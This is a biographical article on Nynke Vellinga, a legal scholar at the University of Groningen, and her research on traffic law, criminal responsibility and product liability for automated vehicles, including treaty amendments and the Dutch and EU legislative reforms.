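# Nynke Vellinga, legal scholar of automated driving at the University of Groningen

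## Education, doctorate and research posts

Nynke E. Vellinga is a senior researcher in the Faculty of Law at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. Legislators wrote traffic rules, and much of the law on accidents, for human drivers, and she studies what happens to those rules when vehicles drive themselves. She took up the subject as a master's student and first published on it in 2014.

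The Geneva Convention on road traffic of 1949 and the Vienna Convention of 1968 underlie many national traffic laws, and states that join them must keep their own rules in line with the treaty text. In *Automated driving and its challenges to international traffic law* (2019), Vellinga counted the word "driver" 30 times in the 35 articles of the Geneva Convention and more than 140 times in the 56 articles of the Vienna Convention. Without a driver, those rules lack a norm-addressee, the person to whom a rule is directed and who must comply with it. She gave an example in *Vehicles without a driver* (2024), an interview by Thomas Vos for the university. A driver must give way to someone coming from the right, but the law puts no such duty on a self-driving car. Manufacturers still build their cars to give way, but if a car fails to do so, it is hard to hold anyone liable.

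Vehicle automation is usually graded from 0 to 5 on a scale from SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. At Levels 1 and 2 the car helps with steering, speed or both while the human keeps watching the road. At Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, with a human ready to take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself for part of a trip and a Level 5 vehicle for all of it. Vellinga uses the term "automated vehicle" only for Levels 4 and 5. The system takes over the "dynamic driving task", which consists of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to it. A human still chooses the destination, which is not part of this task.

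Even a small accident can involve three kinds of law. Suppose a driver reaches a crossing without priority signs, fails to give way to a cyclist from the right, and hits him. The driver has broken a rule of traffic law, which is public law. Criminal liability is the punishment the state can impose on the driver for breaking that rule. Civil liability is the duty to compensate the cyclist, who under Dutch law can claim from the car's owner, whoever was driving. Vellinga points out that breaking a traffic rule can itself give rise to a claim for damages, though this link matters less in a country with a no-fault scheme, which pays victims regardless of fault. If the car drives itself, the cyclist can still claim from the owner, but there is no driver who is bound by the traffic rule or can be prosecuted for breaking it.

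### From the master's thesis to the doctorate

Vellinga took a master's in Dutch law at Groningen, where Professor A.J. Verheij supervised her thesis and Professor F.T. Oldenhuis was second assessor. In October 2014, while still a student, she published an adapted version in *Verkeersrecht*, a Dutch journal of traffic law, as *De civielrechtelijke aansprakelijkheid voor schade veroorzaakt door een autonome auto* ("Civil liability for damage caused by an autonomous car"). In this first publication, she took a collision with a cyclist at a crossing and compared who would have to pay if the car was an ordinary one and if it drove itself.

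Vellinga took her definition of a self-driving car from Florida law, which defined it as a vehicle with technology that can drive it without active control or monitoring by a human. She called the person who starts the car and tells it to drive the "user", and kept "driver" for ordinary cars. Her later work includes the user among the people who might legally count as the driver.

In 2014 it was unclear how soon self-driving cars would reach the market. Vellinga cited Jürgen Leohold, head of research at Volkswagen, who thought it would take fifty years before consumers could buy one, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who expected his company's system to be ready for the market within five. Brin's estimate proved much closer. By early 2020, Google's sister company Waymo was running a trial taxi service with self-driving cars in Phoenix, Arizona. Vellinga also wrote in the article, and has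 maintained since, that the owner of a self-driving car has no influence on how it drives, while the producer decides nearly everything through the software.

In 2015 she co-wrote a report for the Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and the Environment on the legal room for testing self-driving cars on public roads. A shortened version, *Testen van autonome of zelfrijdende auto’s op de openbare weg* (Vellinga, Vellinga and van Wees, 2016), appeared in *Verkeersrecht* in June 2016. Wim (W.H.) Vellinga, a former editor of the journal, was an advocate-general in extraordinary service at the Dutch Supreme Court, one of the lawyers who write independent advisory opinions for that court. Kiliaan (K.A.P.C.) van Wees taught private law at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. Nynke Vellinga signed as external clerk at the regional disciplinary tribunal for healthcare in Groningen, which hears complaints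 against health professionals. The three surveyed the rules on road tests in Germany, Sweden, several American states and the United Kingdom before turning to the Netherlands, and she has continued to compare legal systems in her later work.

Vellinga told Vos that she started her doctoral research at Groningen in the same year, 2016, and that her thesis came out three and a half years later, which puts the start at around the time of the June article. She recalled that companies such as Google were running promising experiments and that the Netherlands had no form of legislation for self-driving cars, which is a slight overstatement. The government had changed the rules in 2015 so that it could exempt test vehicles, and the ministry report dealt with that kind of testing, but the country had no law for the ordinary use of such cars after the tests.

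Safety was the main reason to want self-driving cars on the road. Vellinga told Vos that people cause more than 90% of accidents, a figure cited throughout the literature on automated driving. In her own writing she traces it to a 2015 report by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agency was counting "critical reasons", roughly the last failure before a crash, and it warned readers not to treat these as the cause. The figure therefore doesn't show that self-driving cars would have avoided nine in ten crashes. Her legal argument doesn't depend on that claim, because she expects self-driving cars to make mistakes too, and every remaining accident raises the question of who is responsible.

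### The thesis

*Legal Aspects of Automated Driving: On Drivers, Producers, and Public Authorities* appeared in 2020. The University of Groningen (2020) lists it at 255 pages and offers it open access. Vellinga asks whether the European Union needs legislative measures on traffic law and civil liability before self-driving cars can be used on its public roads and, if so, which ones.

She explained the scope to Dutch practitioners in *Juridische aspecten van het gebruik van autonome auto's*, published in the March 2020 issue of *Verkeersrecht*. Self-driving cars raise questions about driving licences, criminal liability, data protection, technical requirements and insurance, among other things. She concentrated on the two fields she considered most important at the time, road traffic law and civil liability. She examined traffic legislation, where the problem is the absence of a driver, and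 the changing legal roles of the parties involved with the car. She also examined the liability of producers under the European rules on defective products and that of the road authority, the body responsible for the road.

Her starting point is a Level 5 vehicle, and she leaves Levels 0 to 4 out of the Dutch summary. The choice makes sense because nobody expects the person in a Level 5 car to intervene, so a lawyer can ask what the rules mean without a driver and need not first work out who was in charge at a given second. But Level 5 differs from the cars that have since reached the road. When Jelle Posthuma interviewed her for *Traffic law must be completely overhauled for self-driving cars* (2025), her examples of progress abroad were California's automated taxis and the admission of Level 4 cars to the German Autobahn. Her 2019 article on the traffic conventions covers both Level 4 and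 Level 5, so it is the better guide to her views on vehicles that drive themselves for only part of a trip.

Vellinga published parts of the research separately. *From the testing to the deployment of self-driving cars* (2017) compares the different legal instruments that California, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands used to regulate tests. She submitted the article on the conventions to the journal *Law, Innovation and Technology* in August 2018, and it was published in September 2019. In it she compares four ways of adapting the treaties and recommends one that draws on a doctrine of Dutch law.

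The part on producers circulates as a 21-page paper, *Automated Driving: Liability of the Software Producer and the Producer of the Automated Vehicle* (2020), which she had written by May 2019. In it she considers a car with self-learning software, which may learn something wrong as it drives and no longer recognise worn lane markings. She asks whether the car's producer is liable for the resulting crash, what happens if the fault lay in a software update, and whether an update is a "product" at all.

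### Research posts since 2020

Vellinga was already a postdoctoral researcher at the Groningen law faculty when the Dutch summary appeared. She joined its Security, Technology and e-Privacy (STeP) research group, part of the Department of Transboundary Legal Studies, and her research broadened there. According to *Nynke Elske Vellinga*, a profile on the website of the Information Society Law Center, a research centre in Milan, one of her main interests became the legal framework for cybersecurity in automated vehicles, which she studied as part of the Cybersecurity Noord-Nederland project. She also remained interested in road tests. Her talk *Trial and error* contrasted Britain's reliance on non-binding guidance with the binding rules of the Netherlands.

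She also looked for collaborators outside traffic law. She and Trix Mulder wrote an abstract for the 2020 conference of BILETA, a British and Irish association for law and technology. Their *Automated Decision-making in Automated Driving* (2020) is about balancing individual autonomy with the safety of everyone on the road.

She then joined a focus group on AI for autonomous and assisted driving at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. In December 2021 the group approved a technical report she edited, ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), on the ethical and legal aspects of continually monitoring automated vehicles. The report is not binding. A lawyer who edits such a report has to deal with what the systems can record. She told Vos that she also goes to many technology conferences to learn what is possible, and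 that the engineers she meets there are sometimes suspicious at first because they fear she has come to point out the rules to them.

Alongside her work in Groningen, Vellinga was an international research fellow at the Milan centre for 2022–2023 and again for 2023–2025. The centre is part of the "Cesare Beccaria" Department of Legal Sciences at the University of Milan.

By August 2024 the University of Groningen listed her as a senior researcher. On 18 September she joined the Young Academy Groningen, a body of early-career researchers at the university. She already knew it from its lunches for young researchers, and told Vos that its commitment to new policies within the university had attracted her most.

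Vellinga now regularly advises the government. She concluded in her thesis that a good deal of law needed to change, and she told Vos, "now I'm working on how to shape those laws". She had recently completed two more studies for the infrastructure ministry, both about the legal treatment of automated driving systems, according to her University of Groningen profile in April 2025. The same profile lists her contributions to a seminar on digital society and to courses in comparative tort law and health law. She also supervises bachelor's and master's theses and teaches in a short course on AI for policymakers.

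Vellinga is also affiliated with Groningen's Jantina Tammes School of Digital Society, Technology and AI, which brings together researchers from different faculties. She joined as a "JTS Scholar", a title open to anyone from postdoc to professor who works in the school's fields. Her English-language University of Groningen staff page still gave that title in January 2026, but the newest version of the Dutch-language page, *dr. N.E. (Nynke) Vellinga* (April 2026), lists her as the school's theme coordinator for autonomous systems. She remains a senior researcher at the university.

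She wanted lawyers at the school to meet people with other kinds of expertise in the same machines. "I am not an engineer", she told Posthuma, explaining that colleagues describe the technology to her in lay terms and she tells them whether a plan is legally feasible. She also wanted to include ethical and psychological questions, since rules have to fit the society that will live with them. Her first plan was a conference on autonomous transport and the law. It seems to have taken place, as the University of Groningen lists among her latest publications a report on a congress called "Driven by AI", about a future with autonomous vehicles and vessels.

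## Who counts as the driver of an automated vehicle

The Vienna and Geneva Conventions both require every moving vehicle to have a driver. In her 2019 article on the two treaties, Vellinga argued that an automated vehicle has no driver, because nobody connected with it does what the treaties require of one. The member states would therefore have to amend the treaties or agree on a new interpretation to accommodate such vehicles. At the time, 97 states belonged to the Geneva Convention and 77 to the Vienna Convention.

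### Why the vehicle has no driver

The Vienna Convention defines a driver, almost circularly, as "any person who drives a motor vehicle or other vehicle", and the term also covers cyclists and people guiding cattle. When delegates discussed the Geneva text in 1949, the French representative objected that it did not define the word at all, and the French version of that treaty adds people who have effective control of a vehicle. WP.1, the United Nations body that keeps both treaties up to date, later debated the meaning without reaching a clear position.

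Vellinga looked for more detail in the law of Germany and the Netherlands, which both belong to the Vienna Convention. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2017 that a driver is someone who starts to set the vehicle in motion, keeps it moving, or is busy operating it or dealing with traffic. Dutch courts ask whether a person influences the vehicle's direction or speed by operating its controls, wherever that person is. A passenger who pulls the handbrake is the driver at that moment, and so is someone who walks beside a car with its engine running and steers through the open window. A car under tow can also have a driver, as long as someone can steer it.

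She concluded from these cases that a driver decides on direction and speed by operating at least some of the controls, and that these actions take effect immediately. The treaties themselves show that the driver must be human. The word "person" could in principle include a company, but the Vienna Convention also requires drivers to hold a driving permit and be physically and mentally fit.

That rules out the manufacturer, the company that programmed the software, and the self-driving system itself, even though the system performs the whole dynamic driving task. Vellinga considered a 2016 letter in which the US road safety agency told Google that, under certain technical standards, the system could be the "driver" because it did the driving. She thought this reasoning would be hard to apply to the treaties, because they give drivers rights and duties, while technical standards mention the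 driver mainly as a passive object, such as someone who must be able to see a warning signal.

The user is human, but chooses only the destination and never decides to brake, swerve or turn left. In a footnote, Vellinga allowed that a user who pulls an emergency brake might be the driver for that moment. She also considered the rule that a driver must be able to control the vehicle at all times. It might permit a driver to let the car steer while remaining able to take over, but there would still have to be a driver.

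Vellinga's argument that neither the manufacturer nor the system is the driver is strong because it is based on the treaties' requirements. Her argument that the user is not the driver is weaker, because courts in two countries cannot settle what a treaty means for all its members. The German definition of a driver also includes a person who starts to set the vehicle in motion, which could describe someone pressing a start button. *New technologies and old treaties*, a paper on the same driver requirement, lists a reading very close to Vellinga's as one of several.

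### Four remedies

One of Vellinga's examples is the rule in Article 11 of the Vienna Convention that drivers must overtake on the left in countries with right-hand traffic. If an automated vehicle overtakes on the right in such a country and has no driver, nobody has broken the rule.

She took her first remedy from shipping and aviation, where traffic rules apply to the craft. When two power-driven vessels meet head-on, each must turn to starboard, and the owner, master or crew can be held responsible if it does not. In aviation, the pilot-in-command is responsible whether or not he is at the controls. A road treaty on this model would require *vehicles* to overtake on the left. The car in the example would have broken the rule, and the law would have to name who is responsible, which could be the manufacturer, the owner, the user or several of them.

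All vehicles would then follow the same rules, however automated they were, and human drivers would keep their present responsibilities. The Vienna Convention already has a rule of this kind, on vehicles that overtake near a pedestrian crossing. A few rules that only a person can follow, such as the duty to wear a seat belt, could stay as they are, but most driving rules in both treaties would have to be reworded. The amendment procedures are slow, the necessary majorities are hard to reach, and the two treaties might diverge. Vellinga suggested that states could avoid these problems by drafting a new convention.

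Under the second remedy, "driver" would mean different things in different rules. This treats the treaties as living instruments, whose interpretation can change with the times. Vellinga gave examples in her 2020 Dutch summary. Where a technical rule protects the driver's view of the road, the "driver" could be the system, so its cameras and sensors would need an unobstructed view. In rules on fitness and licences, "driver" would still mean a human. In the rules of the road, the driver would be whoever or whatever drives, so if the system was driving when the vehicle overtook on the wrong side, the system would count as having done so. States would have to change or delete the treaty definition of a driver, and could record the new meanings in a separate agreement. Legislators might still be unsure whether their national rules complied. The remedy also leaves open who is responsible for what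 the system does.

The third remedy is to count the start button as a control, so that the person who presses it operates the vehicle and is its driver. This would not require amending the treaties, although it would make little sense to demand a licence or physical fitness from someone who never steers. The user would be responsible for the illegal overtaking even if asleep at the time. One could argue that the user accepts how the car drives by pressing the button. In 2019 Vellinga left it to the treaty parties to decide whether that was enough. In the Dutch summary she went further and recommended giving responsibility to a party that can prevent dangerous driving.

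The fourth remedy does this through *functioneel daderschap*, a Dutch doctrine under which one party's act can count as the act of another party that had power over the act and accepted it. The law would attribute the system's driving to the manufacturer, which Vellinga called a "vicarious driver". If the system overtook on the wrong side, the law would treat the manufacturer as having done so, and the authorities could fine the manufacturer or perhaps withdraw the vehicle's approval. States would need to delete the definition of "driver", which she considered a minimal change.

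### The manure case

The doctrine has a long history in Dutch law, but Vellinga relied mainly on a Supreme Court judgment of 2003. A company that managed farmland had been convicted of wrongfully using animal manure on it. The company argued, among other things, that it did not own the land and had not given anyone permission to use the manure. The court explained that an offence counts as a company's own when it is reasonable to attribute the conduct to the company, which in principle it is if the conduct took place within the company's sphere.

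The court listed four circumstances, any one of which can bring conduct within that sphere:

- Someone employed by the company, or otherwise working for its benefit, was responsible for the act or omission.
- The conduct was part of the company's normal business.
- The company's business benefited from it.
- The company had the power to decide whether the conduct took place, and accepted this or similar conduct. Failing to take reasonable care to prevent it also counts as acceptance.

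Vellinga's argument depends on the last of these, which the court took from a 1954 judgment known as the "iron wire" case. The manufacturer has power over the driving because it chooses the sensors and has the software programmed, for example to keep a certain distance from the car in front. She inferred acceptance from its decision to put the vehicle, "with all its flaws", into circulation. She thought the same reasoning could apply to self-learning software, since the manufacturer chooses to install it.

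The argument about acceptance is doubtful. A manufacturer that tested its car thoroughly and still missed a rare fault could argue that it took reasonable care and never accepted the illegal overtaking. If selling the car counts as acceptance, every manufacturer accepts every offence by its cars, and the condition excludes nothing. Making manufacturers liable for all these offences may be sensible, but a legislator could enact that rule directly, without the doctrine.

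Vellinga preferred this remedy because it gives responsibility to the party with the most influence over the driving and needs little change to the treaties. The second remedy needs the same deletion, so the advantage of this one is that someone is responsible. She also expected the threat of sanctions to encourage manufacturers to release only vehicles they had tried and tested.

She conceded that heavy fines, or the loss of a vehicle's approval, might deter manufacturers from introducing technology that would make roads safer. She also conceded that many states may have no similar doctrine, so the approach could fit badly with their law. She did not return to either objection in her conclusion. The second objection is serious because the treaty has dozens of members. A state that deletes the definition but has no way to attribute the system's driving to a company is left with the second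 remedy, still without a rule on who is responsible.

The doctrine could also attribute the driving to someone other than the manufacturer. In the Dutch summary, Vellinga wrote that if someone hacks the vehicle, its driving could be attributed to the hacker. In a short English version of her argument, she added that it could also be attributed to an owner who ignores instructions to install a software update. Both had influence over what the car did. She did not say how to divide responsibility if a hacker got in because the owner had skipped an update.

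### Penalties without a driver

In March 2015 Nynke and Wim Vellinga published *Enkele verkeersrechtelijke aspecten van toelating van (deels) zelfrijdende of autonome auto's*, an article in *Verkeersrecht* on admitting self-driving cars to the road. They examined which penalties could still apply under Dutch law when a car has no driver.

Neither the user nor the manufacturer can break a rule addressed to drivers, but the police can also issue a fine based on the registration number. Vellinga and Vellinga thought the registered keeper could be fined this way when a self-driving car broke a traffic rule, although the provision did not seem to be meant for this.

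Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act is broader because it forbids anyone to endanger road safety, including a farmer whose burning hay sends smoke across the road. It could therefore apply to a manufacturer that is careless with its software, and even to the RDW, the vehicle authority, if it allows defective cars on the road. The offence of causing death or serious injury in traffic applies only to people taking part in traffic, so it doesn't cover the manufacturer or the user. They can instead be prosecuted under the general criminal code, which has slightly lower maximum penalties.

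A hacker could be prosecuted for breaking into a computer system and, depending on intent and outcome, for murder, assault or negligently causing death. The two authors also thought that official approval limits what can be expected of the manufacturer and the user, who may assume that an approved car is safe. They lose that protection once they could recognise that the car is not working properly, whether because of a defect or a hacker.

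These provisions allow some offences to be punished even when a vehicle has no driver, but they are a poor substitute for traffic rules. A registered keeper who has little influence over the driving must pay the fine, and Article 5 applies only when there is danger or obstruction, which not every illegal manoeuvre causes.

### The return to shipping law

The same 2015 article already proposed the shipping model for Dutch law. The Dutch rules for inland waterways apply to the vessel, so a vessel approaching from port must give way to one approaching from starboard, and a separate provision makes the skipper responsible for compliance. Vellinga and Vellinga wanted the road rules rewritten in the same way, with the legislator then deciding who was responsible for each car. Nynke Vellinga also drew on maritime and aviation law in a 2019 book chapter, *Automated Driving and the Future of Traffic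 Law*.

She came back to the idea in both of her recent interviews. She told Vos in 2024 that shipping law could inspire new traffic legislation because a skipper is not always at the helm. A year later she described to Posthuma a captain who remains ultimately responsible while a helmsman steers. She did not mention *functioneel daderschap* in either interview.

Vellinga has not said whether she changed her mind. The most likely explanation is that she was discussing treaties in 2019 and Dutch legislation in the two interviews. In 2019 she objected to rewriting two treaties. In the Dutch summary she called the shipping model unsuitable "for the short term" because amendment takes so long, and in English she recommended *functioneel daderschap* "for the near future". Dutch legislators revising Dutch rules don't face that delay, and she had supported the shipping model for Dutch legislation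 since 2015.

The comparison with a captain also has a weakness. A captain can give the helmsman orders, and the autopilots that Vellinga discussed in 2019 still need some supervision, but nobody in a fully automated car has that role. If the law treats the user as the captain, he is again responsible for driving he cannot influence, which was her objection to the start button. If it treats the manufacturer as the captain, the result is much the same as under *functioneel daderschap*. The shipping model provides rules that a driverless car can break, but the legislator still has to choose who is responsible.

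In her comments to Posthuma, Vellinga seems to favour dividing that responsibility between the owner and the manufacturer. She would expect the owner to install updates and check the sensors regularly. The manufacturer would have to ensure that a failure does not create danger, just as level crossing barriers close during a power cut.

### Article 34 bis and the new UN rules

The treaty parties chose a solution that was not among her four. In July 2020 eight states, including Belgium, France, Russia and Sweden, submitted a revised proposal for a new Article 34 bis of the Vienna Convention. Under UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020), a vehicle is deemed to meet the requirement to have a driver while it uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules, any applicable international ones, and national legislation on its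 operation. The article has effect only in the territory of the state whose rules apply, so a country does not have to accept automated vehicles just because its neighbour does.

The proposal also gave "dynamic control" a definition close to that of the dynamic driving task. According to United Nations treaty records, the proposal was formally made in January 2021 and accepted in January 2022. The consolidated text on Overheid.nl (2022), the Dutch government's legal portal, includes the new definition of an automated driving system from 14 July 2022.

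This short amendment took about eighteen months from formal proposal to entry into force, which supports Vellinga's view that small changes were achievable. It removed the obstacle in Article 8 but left the definition of "driver" in place, and the overtaking rule still applies to drivers. Article 34 bis allows an automated vehicle to be on the road without a driver, but it does not determine who has committed the offence if the vehicle overtakes on the right, so national legislators have to decide that. The amendment also applies only to the Vienna Convention, but the Netherlands is a party to both treaties.

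Article 34 bis is also relevant to an older disagreement. In 2014 WP.1 proposed an amendment, now Article 8(5 bis), on systems that "influence the way vehicles are driven". L.S. Lutz argued in a German road law journal that these words implied a human driver alongside the system, so the amendment would not permit fully self-driving cars. Vellinga and Vellinga disagreed, because WP.1's explanation expressly covered systems that a human cannot override. UNECE's memorandum on Article 34 bis distinguishes systems that work alongside a human driver from fully self-driving ones, which fits Lutz's reading better. By 2019 Nynke Vellinga was herself arguing that the treaties still had to be adapted.

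Work has begun on another treaty text. A UN meeting programme, *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025), lists a session on 9 December 2025 about the use of automated vehicles in traffic. A new instrument could do what Vellinga suggested in 2019 and avoid amending the old treaties article by article.

The UN's vehicle standards forum has moved faster, adopting the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, as Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The regulations set safety requirements for vehicles but do not cover who is responsible for a traffic offence.

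### Reform of the Dutch Road Traffic Act

The Netherlands has yet to write the traffic rules that Article 34 bis leaves to each state. Two consultancies evaluated the Road Traffic Act of 1994 and found that it needed modernising to remain effective, according to an infrastructure ministry memo, *Kamerbrief modernisering wegenverkeersregelgeving* (2025). In October 2025 the ministry told parliament how it would approach the modernisation. A month earlier, Vellinga had told Posthuma that she expected a "roadmap" for revising the legislation by the end of the year.

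Some members of parliament wanted faster progress. In April 2026, Goudzwaard complained in *Motie van het lid Goudzwaard* (2026) that several EU countries already allowed automated transport permanently while the Netherlands still had only pilot schemes, and asked the government to propose legislation as soon as possible.

The minister reported on progress on 15 May 2026, in *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026). He accepted the starting point of Vellinga's work, that the current traffic rules were written for human drivers and do not readily suit automated vehicles. One of the ministry's two plans is a bill to allow more kinds of road test. Computable, a Dutch technology publication, had earlier reported that the government wanted the bill to take effect in 2027. By May 2026 it was behind schedule, and the ministry hoped to open a public consultation before the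 end of the year.

The other plan, a "policy compass", matters more for who counts as the driver. It is a preparatory study of how automated vehicles should fit into ordinary traffic, including how to enforce the rules when a system is driving. The ministry was still working on it in May. The ministry is also drawing on an informal group of more than twenty European countries, chaired by the Netherlands since June 2024, which compares national ideas on driving licences, responsibility, liability and penalties. In its letter, the ministry does not choose the shipping model, *functioneel daderschap* or any other way of assigning responsibility.

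Vellinga told Vos in September 2024 that new legislation would take at least five years, which would mean late 2029 at the earliest. Nothing in the May letter suggests that she was too pessimistic. Manufacturers will be able to apply for EU approval under the new UN rules from 2027, so there may be approved vehicles in the Netherlands before the country has decided who is responsible when one commits a traffic offence, such as overtaking on the wrong side.

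## Who pays for damage caused by an automated vehicle

In a 2014 article, Vellinga considered the case of a cyclist hit by a car at a crossing. Vellinga concluded that existing Dutch law gives the cyclist a claim against the car's owner under Article 185 of the Road Traffic Act, even if nobody was driving. This provision protects people outside motor vehicles, mainly cyclists and pedestrians, from the special danger of motor traffic.

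The owner can avoid liability only by proving force majeure, and a technical defect doesn't qualify. The Dutch Supreme Court held in 1942 that the danger of motor vehicles justifies stricter liability than ordinary law imposes, so an owner cannot avoid liability by blaming the vehicle. Vellinga applied this to self-driving cars. The owner has to pay even if a sensor failed and the car didn't detect the cyclist, or if someone hacked the software.

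The cyclist therefore has to prove the same things whichever kind of car hits him. The owner, or the insurer that paid him, can then try to recover the money from the producer if a defect caused the accident. Vellinga expected that a defect would often be the cause when the car was self-driving. But if the owner had not installed updates as instructed, the producer would not be liable for the resulting security flaw.

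### Whether to spare the owner

Vellinga doubted that this was fair to the owner. Suppose the owner and a friend go for a ride, and one of them enters the destination and presses "start". Neither can influence the driving after that, yet only the owner is liable if the car hits the cyclist.

Vellinga considered two ways to help the owner. The first is for courts to reduce the damages on grounds of fairness. They already use the same provision of the Civil Code to protect cyclists and pedestrians. Victims under 14 normally receive full compensation, and older ones at least half, even if they were partly to blame. Reducing the damages to help the owner would turn a provision that protects the weaker party against that party. The second is to treat a defect in a self-driving car as force majeure. The argument for this is that a safer car weakens the reasoning of the 1942 judgment, which relied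 on the danger of motor vehicles.

Either change would send the cyclist to the producer for whatever the owner did not pay. He would have to prove his damage, a defect and that the defect caused the damage, and the producer could raise defences that the owner does not have, so he would be worse off than if an ordinary car had hit him. The legislator could reverse the burden of proof, but Vellinga feared that the cost of insuring against all these claims might slow the development of self-driving cars. She concluded that the owner's liability should stay unchanged for the time being. She added that the owner benefits most from the car and would probably pay a lower insurance premium.

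This can be reconciled with her later objection to treating the user as the driver, which was that the user cannot influence the driving. An owner can insure against having to pay compensation, and the insurer can recover the money from the producer, whereas a criminal penalty stays with the person who receives it. Because motor insurance is compulsory, the owner's liability mainly determines whose insurer pays first.

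Force majeure may become harder to prove. De Bruin (2023), in *Verkeersrecht en Autonome Voertuigen*, expects automated vehicles to anticipate danger better, which would weaken their owners' argument that a cyclist's mistake was unforeseeable.

### Software under the 1985 directive

Any claim against the producer involves the Product Liability Directive of 1985, which the Netherlands implemented in its Civil Code. A producer is liable for damage caused by a defect in his product, even if he was not careless. A product is defective if it does not offer the safety that the public is entitled to expect in the circumstances.

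The directive defines products as movables and adds electricity, but does not mention software. In the 2020 Dutch summary of her thesis, Vellinga found four views in the literature:

- Software is not a product, because it is not a tangible movable.
- The combination of software and a physical carrier is a product.
- Software is a product once it is stored on a physical carrier.
- Software is a product in any form.

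Several member states seemed to take the last view, and Estonian law explicitly treats software as a movable. Only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question for the whole Union. The dispute mattered mainly for software added after the producer put the car on the market, because software already in the car at that point was part of the car.

Van Wees (2018), in *Voertuigautomatisering en productaansprakelijkheid*, thought it arbitrary to treat software differently because it came over the internet, since it serves the same function in the car. He saw nothing in the aims of the Product Liability Directive that justified excluding it, and noted that a European commissioner had told the European Parliament in the late 1980s that the directive applied to software.

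### A faulty update

The directive gives producers six defences, and Vellinga considered two of them especially important for automated vehicles. One frees the producer from liability if the defect probably did not exist when he put the product into circulation.

Suppose a car recognises traffic lights properly when it is sold. A year later, the producer sends out an update that stops it from doing so, and the car drives through a red light and hits someone. The producer can argue that the car was not defective when it was sold. If an update is not a product, the victim cannot rely on a defect in the update either. Vellinga pointed out that a producer could even use this to avoid liability for the self-driving software, by selling the car without it and supplying it after delivery.

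The defence makes sense for a producer who loses all influence over a product once he sells it. The producer of an automated vehicle keeps a great deal of influence through updates, and Vellinga argued that he should not be able to use the defence while he has that influence. The argument is convincing for an update he has just sent out, but it is less clear what should happen when he stops supporting an old model. If his influence ends with the support, he could regain the defence just as the software becomes outdated.

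Self-learning software makes it harder to establish when a defect arose. If the car in Vellinga's paper on software producers stops recognising worn lane markings, the producer could argue that the error arose on the road, long after the sale. The victim could answer that the car was defective from the beginning because it could unlearn something essential to safety. The victim's argument seems stronger, since the producer chose to sell a car that could change in this way.

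### The development risk defence

The other defence applies when the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time the producer put the product into circulation was not enough to discover the defect. If it succeeds, the victim bears the loss. Vellinga thought it wrong that someone who happens to be hit by an automated vehicle should bear the risk of developing a product that benefits society. A producer can include the cost of that risk in the price of the car. The 1985 directive allowed member states to exclude the defence, and she recommended that they do so for automated vehicles. An expert group of the European Commission reached similar conclusions on both defences in November 2019, after she had finished the thesis.

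In 1997 the Court of Justice interpreted the development risk defence narrowly. Producers are judged against the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever they or their competitors actually knew. The defence could still matter for automated vehicles, because their software is too complex to test exhaustively, as Van Wees explained. He cited an estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of test kilometres to demonstrate that self-driving cars are reliable. A producer could argue that no test would have revealed a particular failure. A court might reply that everyone already knew the software would sometimes fail in ways nobody could predict.

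Excluding the defence might also discourage producers. *Self-driving cars and the chilling effect of liability law* (Schellekens, 2015) examined this risk and how insurance could reduce it. Vellinga (2017) also warned that shifting liability from drivers and owners to manufacturers could hold back self-driving cars, and discussed how far insurance could affect this. Her later point about prices partly answers this objection, because a producer can spread the cost of accidents over all his customers. But he has to estimate that cost first, which is difficult for a defect nobody can yet discover, especially if every car of the same model runs the same software.

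Somebody has to bear the loss, and the producer can estimate or spread it much better than an injured passer-by can. That makes Vellinga's proposal persuasive, though it would be safer with insurance that can cover a series of similar accidents.

### The new directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 directive for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It ends the debate about software by defining it as a product, with an exception for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

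The new directive keeps the defence for defects that arise after the sale, but a producer cannot use it if the defect is due to software, including updates, within the producer's control. In the traffic light example, the producer could no longer rely on the car having been sound when it left the factory. Vellinga and others had proposed a very similar change, but there is no evidence that her work led to it.

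The directive also covers producers who stop supporting a model. A producer has control as long as he can supply updates, and he cannot use the defence if the defect is due to a lack of updates needed for safety. Merely deciding to end support therefore doesn't restore the defence. The recitals, which explain the directive, make an exception when the owner fails to install an update that the producer supplied. Vellinga had made the same distinction in 2014.

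Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after the sale. This helps the victim in the example of the worn lane markings.

The outcome on development risk is closer to a compromise. The defence remains the general rule, but the producer must now also show that the defect was undiscoverable while he controlled the product. If he could have discovered a software fault two years after the sale, when he could still update the software, the defence fails. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have stopped member states from excluding the defence. The final text lets them keep existing exclusions and introduce new ones for specific categories of products, if the new exclusions are proportionate and serve a public interest. A government could still adopt Vellinga's proposal for automated vehicles, but it would have to justify the measure and notify the Commission first.

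In September 2025 Vellinga told Posthuma that European rules now make the manufacturer liable if the software fails. But the new rules did not yet apply, and a victim still has to establish a defect. Cars put on the market before the new rules apply remain under the 1985 directive. If one of them receives a faulty update in 2028, a victim could argue that the update is a new product and falls under the new rules, but the courts have yet to decide this.

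### Victims in other cars

Article 185 does not help people in another moving car. In 2014 Vellinga found that a motorist hit by a self-driving car had hardly anyone to sue except the producer, because the user could not intervene and so was not at fault. The Civil Code also makes the possessor of a dangerous, defective object liable, but if the producer is liable for the defect, that liability normally takes precedence.

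De Bruin illustrated the difference with an example. An automated vehicle has just automatically installed an update to its collision-avoidance software. It swerves too late, grazes two cyclists who have ridden through a red light, and hits another car. The cyclists can probably claim from the owner. If they are 14 or older, their compensation can be reduced by up to half because they ignored the light. The woman in the other car has no such claim and would have to either show that the owner did something wrong, even though the car installed the update by itself, or pay for a technical investigation to prove a defect.

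Vellinga suggested in the Dutch summary that the possessor might be liable if the producer escaped liability for a faulty update. De Bruin thought the provision was currently of limited use, because a possessor could easily reply that he did not know of the danger.

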